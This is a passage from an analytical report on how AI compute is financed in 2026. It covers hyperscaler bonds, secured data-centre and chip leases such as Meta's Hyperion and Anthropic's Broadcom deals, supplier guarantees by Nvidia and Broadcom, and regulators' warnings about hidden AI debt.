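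The ECB found that hyperscalers' spreads had also widened compared with those of equally rated companies, especially on longer bonds. It suggested that investors may think the rating agencies are too generous. If so, borrowing is limited by the debt multiple investors will tolerate, which may be lower than the agencies'. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also describes a considerable rise in long-term bond yields as central banks tighten policy, which raises the cost of new borrowing whatever the borrower's spread.

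Hyperscalers have also turned to Europe for more buyers. Amazon's first euro bond sale, in March, raised €14.5 billion and was the largest by any company. Hyperscalers make up only about 1% of the main indices of euro corporate bonds but nearly 10% of new borrowing by non-financial companies. They already account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run. Pension funds and insurers like such long bonds but may hesitate to keep adding debt from the same few companies.

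Long bonds also outlast the chips they pay for, so a company might replace a data centre's chips several times before it repays one bond. New hyperscaler bonds have run two to six years longer on average than those of other companies, according to tradingcenter.it's *BCE e Fed sul rischio IA*.

Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy borrowing had raised hyperscalers' own costs, but that euro-area investors had "absorbed the new issuance smoothly". She said the effects on similar companies' bonds had been small and temporary. She expected AI-related borrowing to grow substantially and said its effect on the euro market was uncertain.

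These companies arguably still borrow little relative to their earnings. CNA counts $279 billion of bonds for all the hyperscalers, which is less than the $348 billion of operating cash that Amazon and Alphabet alone generated in a year. Alphabet's third-quarter bonds came to less than two months of its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

But that measure of earnings makes a company look stronger than it is when its main assets wear out quickly. If Alphabet depreciated $200 billion of capex evenly over six years, the charge would be $33 billion a year, about as much as its total depreciation now. It would eventually have to spend similar sums again to replace the equipment. The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of commitments that big technology companies, together with Anthropic, keep off their balance sheets. The case for more borrowing is therefore strong over a year or two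 but much weaker over the life of a ten-year bond.

### Moving existing chips to training

A hyperscaler can increase training without raising any money by moving chips it already owns from customers to training. The buildings, power and chips are in place, so the change could take weeks or even days. Only some of the chips are suitable, because a large training run needs many of them close together on a fast network. The hyperscaler also loses the revenue those customers would have paid.

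A hyperscaler could triple the $12 billion baseline training budget by moving $24 billion a year of computing, measured at rental prices, to training. This would cost Google Cloud about 20% of its revenue, which was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $123 billion a year. It would cost Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, 13% of its $184 billion a year. A tenfold rise would require moving $108 billion a year, or 88% of Google Cloud's revenue and 59% of AWS's.

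Profits would fall by a larger percentage than sales. The chips would still lose value, draw power and need staff, so almost all the lost revenue would come out of profit. Losing $24 billion in revenue would eliminate more than half of Google Cloud's operating income, now about $44 billion a year, or about a third of AWS's $71 billion.

Those percentages probably understate the difficulty, because both businesses also sell storage, software and other services that don't use AI chips. Existing contracts are another obstacle. Google Cloud has $561 billion of unfulfilled orders, and Ashkenazi expects more than 55% of that to become revenue within two years. That is about $154 billion a year, more than the whole business sells now. Google is already renting computing from other companies, so it has little to spare.

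New chips are easier to redirect than chips customers already use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that pace, it installs 110,000 in 18 days, as many as Google rents from SpaceX, though chips differ in power. Amazon could use a few weeks' deliveries for training and make customers wait for new capacity, without taking away chips they already use. It would still lose sales, because Jassy also said that customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Some of those customers are AI labs, and if Amazon made Anthropic wait so that Amazon could train its own models, the industry's total training might not increase.

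## Loans secured on data centres and chips

A secured lender relies mainly on one asset and the rent it earns, and can take the asset if payments stop, unlike the buyer of a hyperscaler's ordinary bonds. Such loans help a lab with a short financial history borrow to pay for computing, and let a large company expand without adding as much debt to its own accounts.

In most of the large deals, a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own one asset and borrow against it, buys the site or the chips and rents them to a tenant under contract. Lenders advance most of the cost against that rent, and investors supply the rest as equity, which takes the first losses.

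### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Hyperion is a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that a joint venture would own it. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. The development budget of about $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips.

Meta contributed land and unfinished construction work, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, years before the project was finished.

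Blue Owl seems to have borrowed most of its $7 billion share. On 16 October a vehicle called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds paying 6.581% a year and maturing in May 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation of reports on the deal. The equity was about $2.5 billion, according to notes on the website invest24 that quote Bloomberg. On those figures, lenders supplied more than 90% of the money. The debt slightly exceeds the construction budget, presumably because the vehicle owes about $1.8 billion of interest a year and will receive no rent until 2029.

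The leases start that year, according to Meta's *Quarterly report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Meta has committed to four years of rent, totalling $12.31 billion, and can renew for up to 20 years. Four years is short for a building of this kind, since hyperscalers usually sign for at least ten, according to the property news site Bisnow.

Meta offset the short lease with a residual value guarantee covering the campus's first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease and certain other conditions hold, it pays the amount by which the campus's market value falls short of a guaranteed value. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time. For example, if Meta left after four years, when the guaranteed value had fallen to $25 billion, and the campus was worth $10 billion, Meta would owe $15 billion on top of the $12.3 billion of rent it had already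 paid. The guarantee was decisive for lenders, who bid fiercely for the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

None of the vehicle's debt appears on Meta's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle in its accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results. Meta argues that at Hyperion those decisions are about finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it does not control them. It also considers a payment under the guarantee improbable, so it records no liability for it. Meta still puts its maximum loss at $46 billion, which includes its stake, the rent, its remaining construction contributions and the full guarantee.

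### How much a lender will advance

A secured lender starts from the rent the tenant has promised and works out what that rent is worth today. It then lends somewhat less, to leave a margin for things going wrong:

maximum loan = present value of contracted rent ÷ required coverage ratio

If the rent is the same every year, its present value is:

present value = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

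Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years of rent the lender is willing to count. With a coverage ratio of 1.2, the rent could fall by a sixth and still cover the loan payments.

The tenant of the $30 billion site in the earlier rental example pays $7.5 billion a year, which leaves $6.5 billion for lenders and owners after running costs. In this example, lenders charge 6% interest and require coverage of 1.2 if the tenant is strong, or charge 9% and require 1.5 if the tenant is weaker. The last column applies the same proportions to the $430 billion of construction that a tenfold rise in one lab's training budget could require.

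| Tenant and assumed chip life | Maximum loan on a $30 billion site | Equity needed | Equity needed for $430 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tenant, six years | $26.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $48 billion |
| Weaker tenant, six years | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $151 billion |
| Strong tenant, three years | $14.5 billion | $15.5 billion | $222 billion |
| Weaker tenant, three years | $11.0 billion | $19.0 billion | $273 billion |

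In this example, halving the life of the chips reduces the loan more than weakening the tenant does. With a strong tenant and six-year chips, the equity needed for a tenfold rise would be less than half of what Anthropic raised in November. With a weaker tenant and three-year chips, it would exceed the total US listings had raised in 2026 by late November.

The owner could also charge more if the chips had a shorter life. To recover $30 billion in three years with the same return, it would need a yearly fee of $12.5 billion, two-thirds more than before. With a strong tenant, it could then borrow $25.6 billion, nearly as much as for six-year chips. The tenant would pay for the shorter life, so a given training budget would buy less computing.

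The same formula shows why the guarantee mattered so much to Hyperion's lenders. The initial rent averages about $3.1 billion a year. At 6.581% interest and a coverage ratio of 1.12 (MTS's unconfirmed figure), four years of that rent would support only about $9 billion of debt. Twenty years would support about $30 billion, or $24 billion after setting aside Meta's 20% share. The actual debt is between $24 billion and $30 billion, so the lenders must have counted on Meta either staying for most of the 20 years or paying under the guarantee.

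### Anthropic's chip leases

Hyperion's bonds can run for over 23 years because they pay only for buildings and long-lived equipment. A loan secured on the chips must be repaid much faster.

Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment run for five years. The rent totals $161.2 billion, excluding interest, and neither side can cancel except in a default, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. The equipment is mostly tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google and Broadcom design together. If all of it were in use at once, the rent would average about $32 billion a year, over two and a half times the $12 billion baseline for Anthropic's training budget. However, some of the chips will serve customers rather than train models, and Anthropic also has to pay for the buildings and power.

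The largest lease covers $125.2 billion of the total, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The remaining $36 billion is probably the lease behind a separate chip financing that Apollo, an investment firm with a large lending business, led in June 2026, because the two amounts are about the same.

In the June deal, a vehicle set up by Apollo's Atlas SP unit bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes three classes of debt:

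- $6 billion of A1 notes, paying one percentage point more than US Treasuries;
- $24 billion of A2 notes, paying 5.75%;
- $4.5 billion of B notes, paying 8.5%.

If Anthropic stops paying and the vehicle can't sell the chips for enough to repay the A1 and A2 notes, Broadcom must cover the whole shortfall. It gives no such guarantee on the B notes, which pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. That gap gives a rough idea of how much more lenders would charge to rely on Anthropic and the chips alone, though part of it would exist anyway because B noteholders are last in line for repayment. An extra 2.75 points on the $24 billion of A2 notes would add $660 million a year in interest.

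In a larger deal on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. Deliveries should start in 2027. Broadcom's guarantee is weaker than in June, when it guaranteed about 87% of the notes in full. This time, it covers lenders' losses only until they have recovered 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If the new company owed $40 billion and sold the chips for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and they would lose the other $11 billion.

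Lenders may have accepted the weaker guarantee because Anthropic's revenue had grown, or because they charged more interest. They also took on more of the risk that the chips would be hard to lease to another customer. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that this risk is greater for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use TPUs.

The October deal probably finances part of the $125.2 billion lease, since both involve Broadcom chips that arrive from 2027. If so, about half of the leased equipment still needs financing.

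### Other forms of secured lending

A cloud company can also borrow against chips it owns by pledging them and its customer contracts, which the lender can seize after a default. A lease gives financiers a stronger position because their vehicle owns the chips from the start. If the customer defaults, lease investors still have to find another user, and they may have to rent out thousands of older chips just as newer ones arrive.

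Developers often finance a data centre building with a bank construction loan at first. The bank pays out the loan in stages as work proceeds, and the developer usually replaces it with longer-term debt once a tenant has moved in. The bank can then lend the same money to the next project. If long-term investors stop buying that debt, banks are left holding loans they had expected to keep for only a few years.

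Asset-backed securities are one source of that longer-term debt. An owner pools the rents from one or more finished sites and sells bonds that are repaid from those rents. When the bonds are backed by a mortgage on the buildings, they are called commercial mortgage-backed securities. QTS, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone, has used them for a $3.5 billion refinancing, according to MTS. Pooling protects investors if a tenant leaves one site, but it helps much less if demand for AI computing falls everywhere.

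A stronger company can support any of these loans with a guarantee. Meta guarantees the value of a building it plans to use, while Broadcom guarantees debt on equipment it sells. In both cases, the lender can charge less because it relies partly on the guarantor's credit.

### From first offer to first payment

Lenders can commit tens of billions of dollars within weeks of seeing a deal, but most of that money takes much longer to turn into working computers.

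| Deal | Earlier stage | Financing agreed | When the money goes to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, $27.3 billion | Lenders bidding by early September 2025 | 16 October 2025 | About $7 billion paid in by 21 October; leases start in 2029 |
| Anthropic chips, $35 billion | Arrangers seeking investors in late May 2026 | 9 June 2026 | First sites from mid-2026; payments over several years |
| Anthropic chips, $63 billion | Expanded chip partnership announced in April 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Deliveries from 2027 |

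Hyperion's bonds were sold about six weeks after the reported bidding. In the June chip deal, investors' orders were due in the last week of May, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), and Apollo (2026) announced the financing on 9 June. The arrangers had done much of their work before either deal became public. *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal to buy Anthropic its* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two firms were already bringing in additional investors. The full process, from hiring a bank to receiving money, therefore probably takes a few months.

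The June loan pays out over several years, according to *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026), by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Apollo. Staged payment saves the borrower interest on chips that have not arrived, and it means the $35 billion is a limit on borrowing, not a sum already spent.

By June, euro-area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, but the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*.

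The two Anthropic deals total $98 billion, close to the $100 billion of capital it would take to triple one lab's training budget. Lenders agreed to them less than five months apart. But the money pays for chips and networking equipment, not complete sites. The June deal put $35 billion into equipment for little more than one gigawatt, so the round estimate of $30 billion for a complete one-gigawatt site is probably too low for this generation of chips.

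Broadcom's financing platform is supposed to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. At the June deal's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $700 billion, the equivalent of 20 deals of that size in two and a half years.

### Who lends the money

Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds are still the largest type of AI borrowing in 2026. The $98 billion for Anthropic's chips is between a quarter and a half of the amount raised through those bonds, depending on which estimate of the bonds is right. The $98 billion is a minimum for secured lending, since it leaves out construction loans, mortgage-backed bonds and deals for other companies. Meta may soon add to the total. It told investors in the spring that it planned to put $1.5 billion of data-centre assets into another co-development, and MTS mentions reports of a $13 billion vehicle for a Texas campus.

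Private credit supplied most of the money in the two deals whose buyers are partly known. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion (66%) of Hyperion's debt, according to MTS. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion (11%), according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025). These were bonds, but the vehicle sold them privately to a small group of funds and other institutions.

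The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* reports that banks bought the $6 billion of A1 notes in the June chip deal, or 17% of the debt. If funds and insurers bought the rest, their share was 83%. Blackstone took part through its credit and insurance business, and Private Equity Wire reports that the buyers included investors that owe money many years from now. These are typically life insurers and pension funds, which like loans with predictable payments.

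The October deal relied more on banks. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had to persuade the lenders personally, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. The banks plan to sell the debt on bond markets in 2027. Until they do, they carry the risk that interest rates rise or demand for the debt falls, and they may be reluctant to make another loan of the same size. A few large investors can complete a deal quickly, but an investor that already holds $18 billion of debt on a single campus may not want much more.

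### The ECB's $4 trillion estimate

In November 2026, the ECB estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion in promised payments not recorded as debt at the end of June. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* gives a figure of $4.5 trillion, 287% more than the ECB found in 2025, which implies an earlier total of about $1.2 trillion.

The ECB added up commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic, including years of promised payments for data centres, cloud computing and chips. Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease on its balance sheet only when the asset is ready to use. Until then, the company discloses the lease in the notes to its accounts, where many purchase commitments also appear.

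Protos reports that the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments at seven of the same companies, made up of more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion at the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025, more than the debt on their balance sheets, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The three counts cover different companies and dates, and probably different kinds of commitment, so the growth between them is hard to measure.

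Meta's accounts show what such a total contains. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $183 billion of leases that had not yet started and $238 billion of other non-cancelable commitments, against $59 billion of bonds. The leases begin between 2026 and 2036 and last up to 30 years. About $90 billion of the other commitments was due by the end of 2027. Meta has committed to pay far more than it has borrowed, but most of the payments will be spread over many years.

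The $4 trillion is therefore better understood as evidence of how much future revenue these companies have already committed, not as a total of their loans or of the money available for training. Those commitments limit how much more lenders can safely lend them. The figure may also count some spending twice. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from Google, and Google promises to buy the chips from Broadcom, both promises can enter the total.

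The ECB compared the rapid shift to debt with the dotcom and subprime bubbles, though it did not call AI a bubble, according to Realtid. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks for customers who were slow to arrive. In the 2000s, banks moved home loans into vehicles whose investors often could not judge the risk. AI lending has something in common with each, because repayment depends on future demand and much of the debt is in complicated vehicles.

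Other institutions share parts of this concern. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, called the use of such vehicles and private-credit agreements "shadow borrowing" in its 2026 annual report, according to razomua.media's *Five Companies Spend a Trillion Dollars on AI*. The BIS also warned that a loss of optimism about AI could do serious financial damage. In April, the Bank of England said weaknesses in risky credit markets, including private credit, were getting worse and asked for more work on AI risks, Shaping Tomorrow reports. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has focused on circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another.

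Two days before the ECB published its estimate, its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, gave a speech linking private credit's growing role in AI to high leverage, poor transparency and connections with banks and insurers (Realtid, *ECB varnar*). Regulators who act on these warnings could make lending slower or more expensive, though the warnings themselves don't cap it.

### Whether strong tenants limit the losses

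Lenders object to the comparison with subprime mortgages because many subprime borrowers had poor credit, whereas Meta, the tenant, is among the most creditworthy companies in the world. S&P rated Hyperion's bonds A+ largely because of their contractual link to Meta. Jamshid Ehsani, a partner at Apollo, describes AI computing as a new kind of asset with "contracted cash flows" and growing demand, according to Quartz. Apollo earns money from these deals, but a lender with a binding lease can indeed survive a fall in rental prices as long as the tenant keeps paying.

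The ECB simulated a severe global shock to private credit and found that direct losses to euro-area financial institutions would be limited, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could suffer larger indirect losses as the prices of risky loans, bonds and shares fell together.

The argument is much stronger for Meta than for Anthropic. Meta can pay Hyperion's rent from its advertising business even if AI disappoints. Anthropic's five largest computing deals by stated value would together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic may be able to pay comfortably if revenue keeps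 growing quickly, but if growth stalls, it may lack the cash even if the lease is non-cancelable. Reuters reports that some defaults would also make a large part of the rent due at once. That would protect the lessors' claim but worsen Anthropic's position.

Broadcom's guarantees are supposed to protect lenders if Anthropic defaults. But Anthropic accounts for about half of the computing capacity that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028, according to The Daily Upside, so Broadcom would lose much of its expected business just as lenders asked it to pay. TPU prices would probably be falling at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

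Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion on the October deal and $30 billion on the June notes, which together exceed the $58 billion of AI chip sales it expects this year. Its sales are growing fast, and it would owe the full $73 billion only if the chips lost almost all their value soon after delivery, but each new guarantee makes the earlier ones less reliable. To finance the rest of Anthropic's equipment on similar terms, lenders would have to accept more exposure to Broadcom or find another guarantor.

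## Financing by chip and cloud suppliers

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing can also help customers pay for them, which is called vendor financing. Broadcom's guarantees of Anthropic's chip debt are one example. Suppliers can often move faster than other investors because they know what a lab has ordered and earn a margin on each sale. But their support makes it harder to tell how much demand comes from customers who could pay without help.

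### Five forms of support

The simplest way for a supplier to finance a lab is to buy its shares. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. As part of Amazon's deal, OpenAI will use two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Verdict. Some of Amazon's investment will therefore return to it as fees.

Suppliers also lend to labs. According to Mint, Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

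A supplier that guarantees a lease may never have to pay anything. At Lake Mariner, a data-centre site that TeraWulf is building, the cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the project's debt. Lenders have provided $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest, and Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Google backs Fluidstack's rent at four other sites too, and Epoch AI puts the debt on all five at $15.2 billion.

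Nvidia gives similar help to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. Lenders usually want a single customer to reserve most of a data centre before financing it. Nvidia signs a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to pay for part of the capacity whether or not it uses it, and in return receives a share of the rental revenue above that guaranteed minimum, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*.

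A supplier can also pay a customer in its own shares. In October 2025 the chip company AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million of its shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600. At $600, the full holding would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for chips, so the warrant works like a discount at the expense of AMD's other shareholders. OpenAI planned to receive the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to James in Tom's Hardware.

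Finally, a supplier can provide computing on credit. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on its chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a 9% note and made no repayments, it would owe $1.56 billion after five years.

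The $42 billion would cover about 20 months of average rent on Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease. Broadcom has some protection because, according to Reuters, Anthropic had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April. Some defaults would also stop Anthropic from using the notes to pay its rent, so it could lose the credit when it needed it most.

### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent, which is normally not binding, for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would invest the money in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Two months later Nvidia's results presentation still included OpenAI's plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts, according to Converge Digest, but Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that the two companies might never sign a final agreement.

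Nvidia then agreed to buy $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's March 2026 round. This purchase seems to have replaced the original plan. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had invested or committed nearly $50 billion across all frontier labs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off ‘Circular Financing’ Fears After Massive Sales Beat*. The $30 billion for OpenAI and the $10 billion that Nvidia had offered Anthropic make up $40 billion of that, so the total can't include another $70 billion promised to OpenAI.

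Nvidia's largest support for OpenAI is now a guarantee to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI doesn't pay. It applies to a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing in Piketon, Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, and Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

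Nvidia was negotiating a larger guarantee, of $250 billion, according to press reports cited in cash.ch's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Anmietung seiner Chips*. Nvidia reduced its commitment in August after Kress became sceptical of the deal's size, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*.

The $105 billion is close to the $100 billion in Nvidia's original letter, which OpenAI could have spent on training. But the $105 billion is a guarantee, so it only helps the campus developer borrow from someone else.

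### Suppliers as Anthropic shareholders

According to Anthropic, seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of its shares alongside its November listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

Anthropic did not disclose how much each company bought. Mint reports that Google had an option on up to $10 billion. If Google used the whole option, the other six companies spent about $2.7 billion each on average.

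The buyers come from several stages of the supply chain. Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, while AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia design AI chips. TSMC manufactures chips for them, and Micron makes memory. All seven therefore benefit when Anthropic buys more computing, even if some of them don't sell to it directly.

The $26.0 billion would cover the extra cost of tripling Anthropic's $12 billion training budget for about 13 months. It also came all at once, unlike most of the supplier money in Anthropic's prospectus:

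| Supplier | Potential financing | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $42 billion | Only for rent on Broadcom's chips |
| Google | $20 billion | Performance targets |
| Amazon | $15 billion | $5 billion at a time, as computing capacity reaches set milestones |

The amounts, from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, total $77 billion. Rijo gives a higher figure for Google, $30 billion, which Google can tie to revenue targets. The difference may be money that Google has already paid. Mint lists Amazon's $15 billion separately from an option to invest another $20 billion, but the two probably overlap, with one $5 billion payment already made. Adding them could therefore overstate Amazon's total.

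The conditions on this money limit how far it can speed up training. Amazon pays as capacity arrives, and Broadcom's credit starts only when Anthropic owes rent, so neither helps much if chips or power are late. The money also ties Anthropic to particular suppliers. According to Reuters, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

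### When the money comes back

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it on the company's chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to October. At that margin, the chips cost the supplier about $2 billion to make. Ignoring tax and overheads, the two companies would report the following:

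| | Chip supplier | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion of shares in the lab | $10 billion raised |
| Chip sale | $8 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit | $8 billion of chips |
| Change in cash | Down $4 billion | Up $2 billion |

The remaining $2 billion of cash went to the factories and memory makers that produced the chips. The investment and the sale total $18 billion but provide no net new capital.

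Accounting timing also makes the deal look better than it is. The supplier books its $6 billion profit straight away. If the lab spreads the cost of the chips evenly over six years, it records only $1.3 billion of expense in the first year.

The lab gains $8 billion of computing that it might not have been able to afford, so its training budget can rise without any net new capital. The supplier's shareholders bear the cost, since the company could otherwise have paid them the $10 billion. If the supplier instead raises the $10 billion by selling bonds to pension funds, the full amount is net new capital because it came from outside the industry.

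By this test, Anthropic's listing brought in far more new money than OpenAI's March round. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from public investors and $26.0 billion from its suppliers, so 78% of the total was net new capital. Amazon and Nvidia provided about two-thirds of OpenAI's round, which leaves at most $42 billion of net new capital. That figure still includes an undisclosed sum from Microsoft and $30 billion from SoftBank, whose subsidiary is building the Ohio campus for OpenAI.

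A supplier's guarantee brings in more outside money than a share purchase, at least while the customer keeps paying. Banks, insurers and funds supply the cash, and the supplier pays only if the customer defaults. Epoch AI argues that this makes financing unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The unguaranteed B notes in Anthropic's June chip deal are only weak evidence for that view, because they were a small part of the debt and paid more interest.

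### Why suppliers take the risk

A supplier can absorb losses that would ruin an ordinary lender because it also profits from the sale. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $100 that cost it $25 to make, and the customer borrows the full price from a bank. If Nvidia guarantees 25% of the loan and has to pay the full $25, it still makes $50. If it guarantees 85% and has to pay the full $85, it loses $10. A bank that lent the $100 without a guarantee would have only a few dollars of interest to offset its losses.

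Nvidia also sees orders from most of the industry, which helps it judge whether another customer would take the chips after a default. Kress said in August that labs were growing faster than their finances could support and that they were limited by computing power rather than customer demand. She argued that Nvidia's investments would earn excellent returns at limited risk. Nvidia profits from the deals, so its confidence is weak evidence, but rental prices give it some support. Kress said in November that customers renewing contracts for Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

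Rental prices are weaker evidence of demand because suppliers fund some of the renters. A lab with money from Nvidia can outbid other users, and the higher price then looks like independent demand. Supplier funding could hide a weakening market for as long as the funding continues.

The other objection is that a single fall in demand would hurt a supplier in several ways. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* notes that, in addition to its guarantees, Nvidia held $72.5 billion of stakes in other companies. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia would lose sales, its stakes would lose value, and lenders could ask it to pay on the guarantees. Broadcom runs the same risk with Anthropic.

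Lending to customers can go wrong, as it did for Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s Lucent lent money to new telecom companies so that they could buy its products, and guaranteed loans from other lenders. By September 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, or about 24% of its $34 billion annual revenue. Many of those customers failed when the telecom boom ended, and Lucent's revenue had fallen to about $12 billion by 2002. It eventually cut its workforce by about two-thirds, and in 2006 it merged with the French company Alcatel.

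In a 2004 complaint, the SEC said Lucent had also promised some distributors that it would take back equipment they couldn't sell, but had recorded the deliveries as final sales. The SEC put the improperly recorded revenue at about $1.1 billion. The hidden promises made demand look stronger than it was. Nvidia, by contrast, publishes the size of its guarantees.

By the same measure, Nvidia's exposure is larger than Lucent's was. Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion by late October, about a third of its $362 billion in revenue over the previous four quarters. They are also more concentrated, with 89% of the total for the Ohio campus.

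Nvidia, however, is much better able to pay than Lucent was. Its free cash flow was $43.8 billion in the latest quarter, and about eight months of cash flow at that rate would cover every guarantee. The comparison with Lucent is therefore much more useful for showing what happens when sales and guarantees fail together than for predicting that Nvidia will collapse.

### Nvidia's stricter terms

Nvidia had begun to pull back before Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned in November. In October he told neocloud executives in Berlin that they would have to collect upfront payments from their customers if they wanted Nvidia's chips.

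On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds that would take effect only if the companies found their own financing and got the equipment running. If a project missed its deadlines, she said, "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore" (Observer, *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing*, 2026). Nvidia would choose more carefully which companies to help and would give high priority to sites, power connections and building shells.

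Her reported remarks were mainly about whether customers could finance and finish their projects, and did not warn that customers were failing to pay for chips already delivered. Nvidia's customers took an average of 64 days to pay, up from 60 a quarter earlier, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026). At Nvidia's current sales, four extra days amount to about $5 billion of additional credit. Nvidia attributed the slower payment to the launch of its Rubin chips and to longer payment terms for customers with good credit ratings.

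Investors were already worried about weaker borrowers. CoreWeave, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, had sold bonds in June with a yield of 9.625%. By mid-November the yield had risen to nearly 15%, according to CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*. There had been no new AI deals in the American market for riskier corporate bonds for a month. A UBS analyst estimated that a retreat by Nvidia could take $50 billion or more out of the market.

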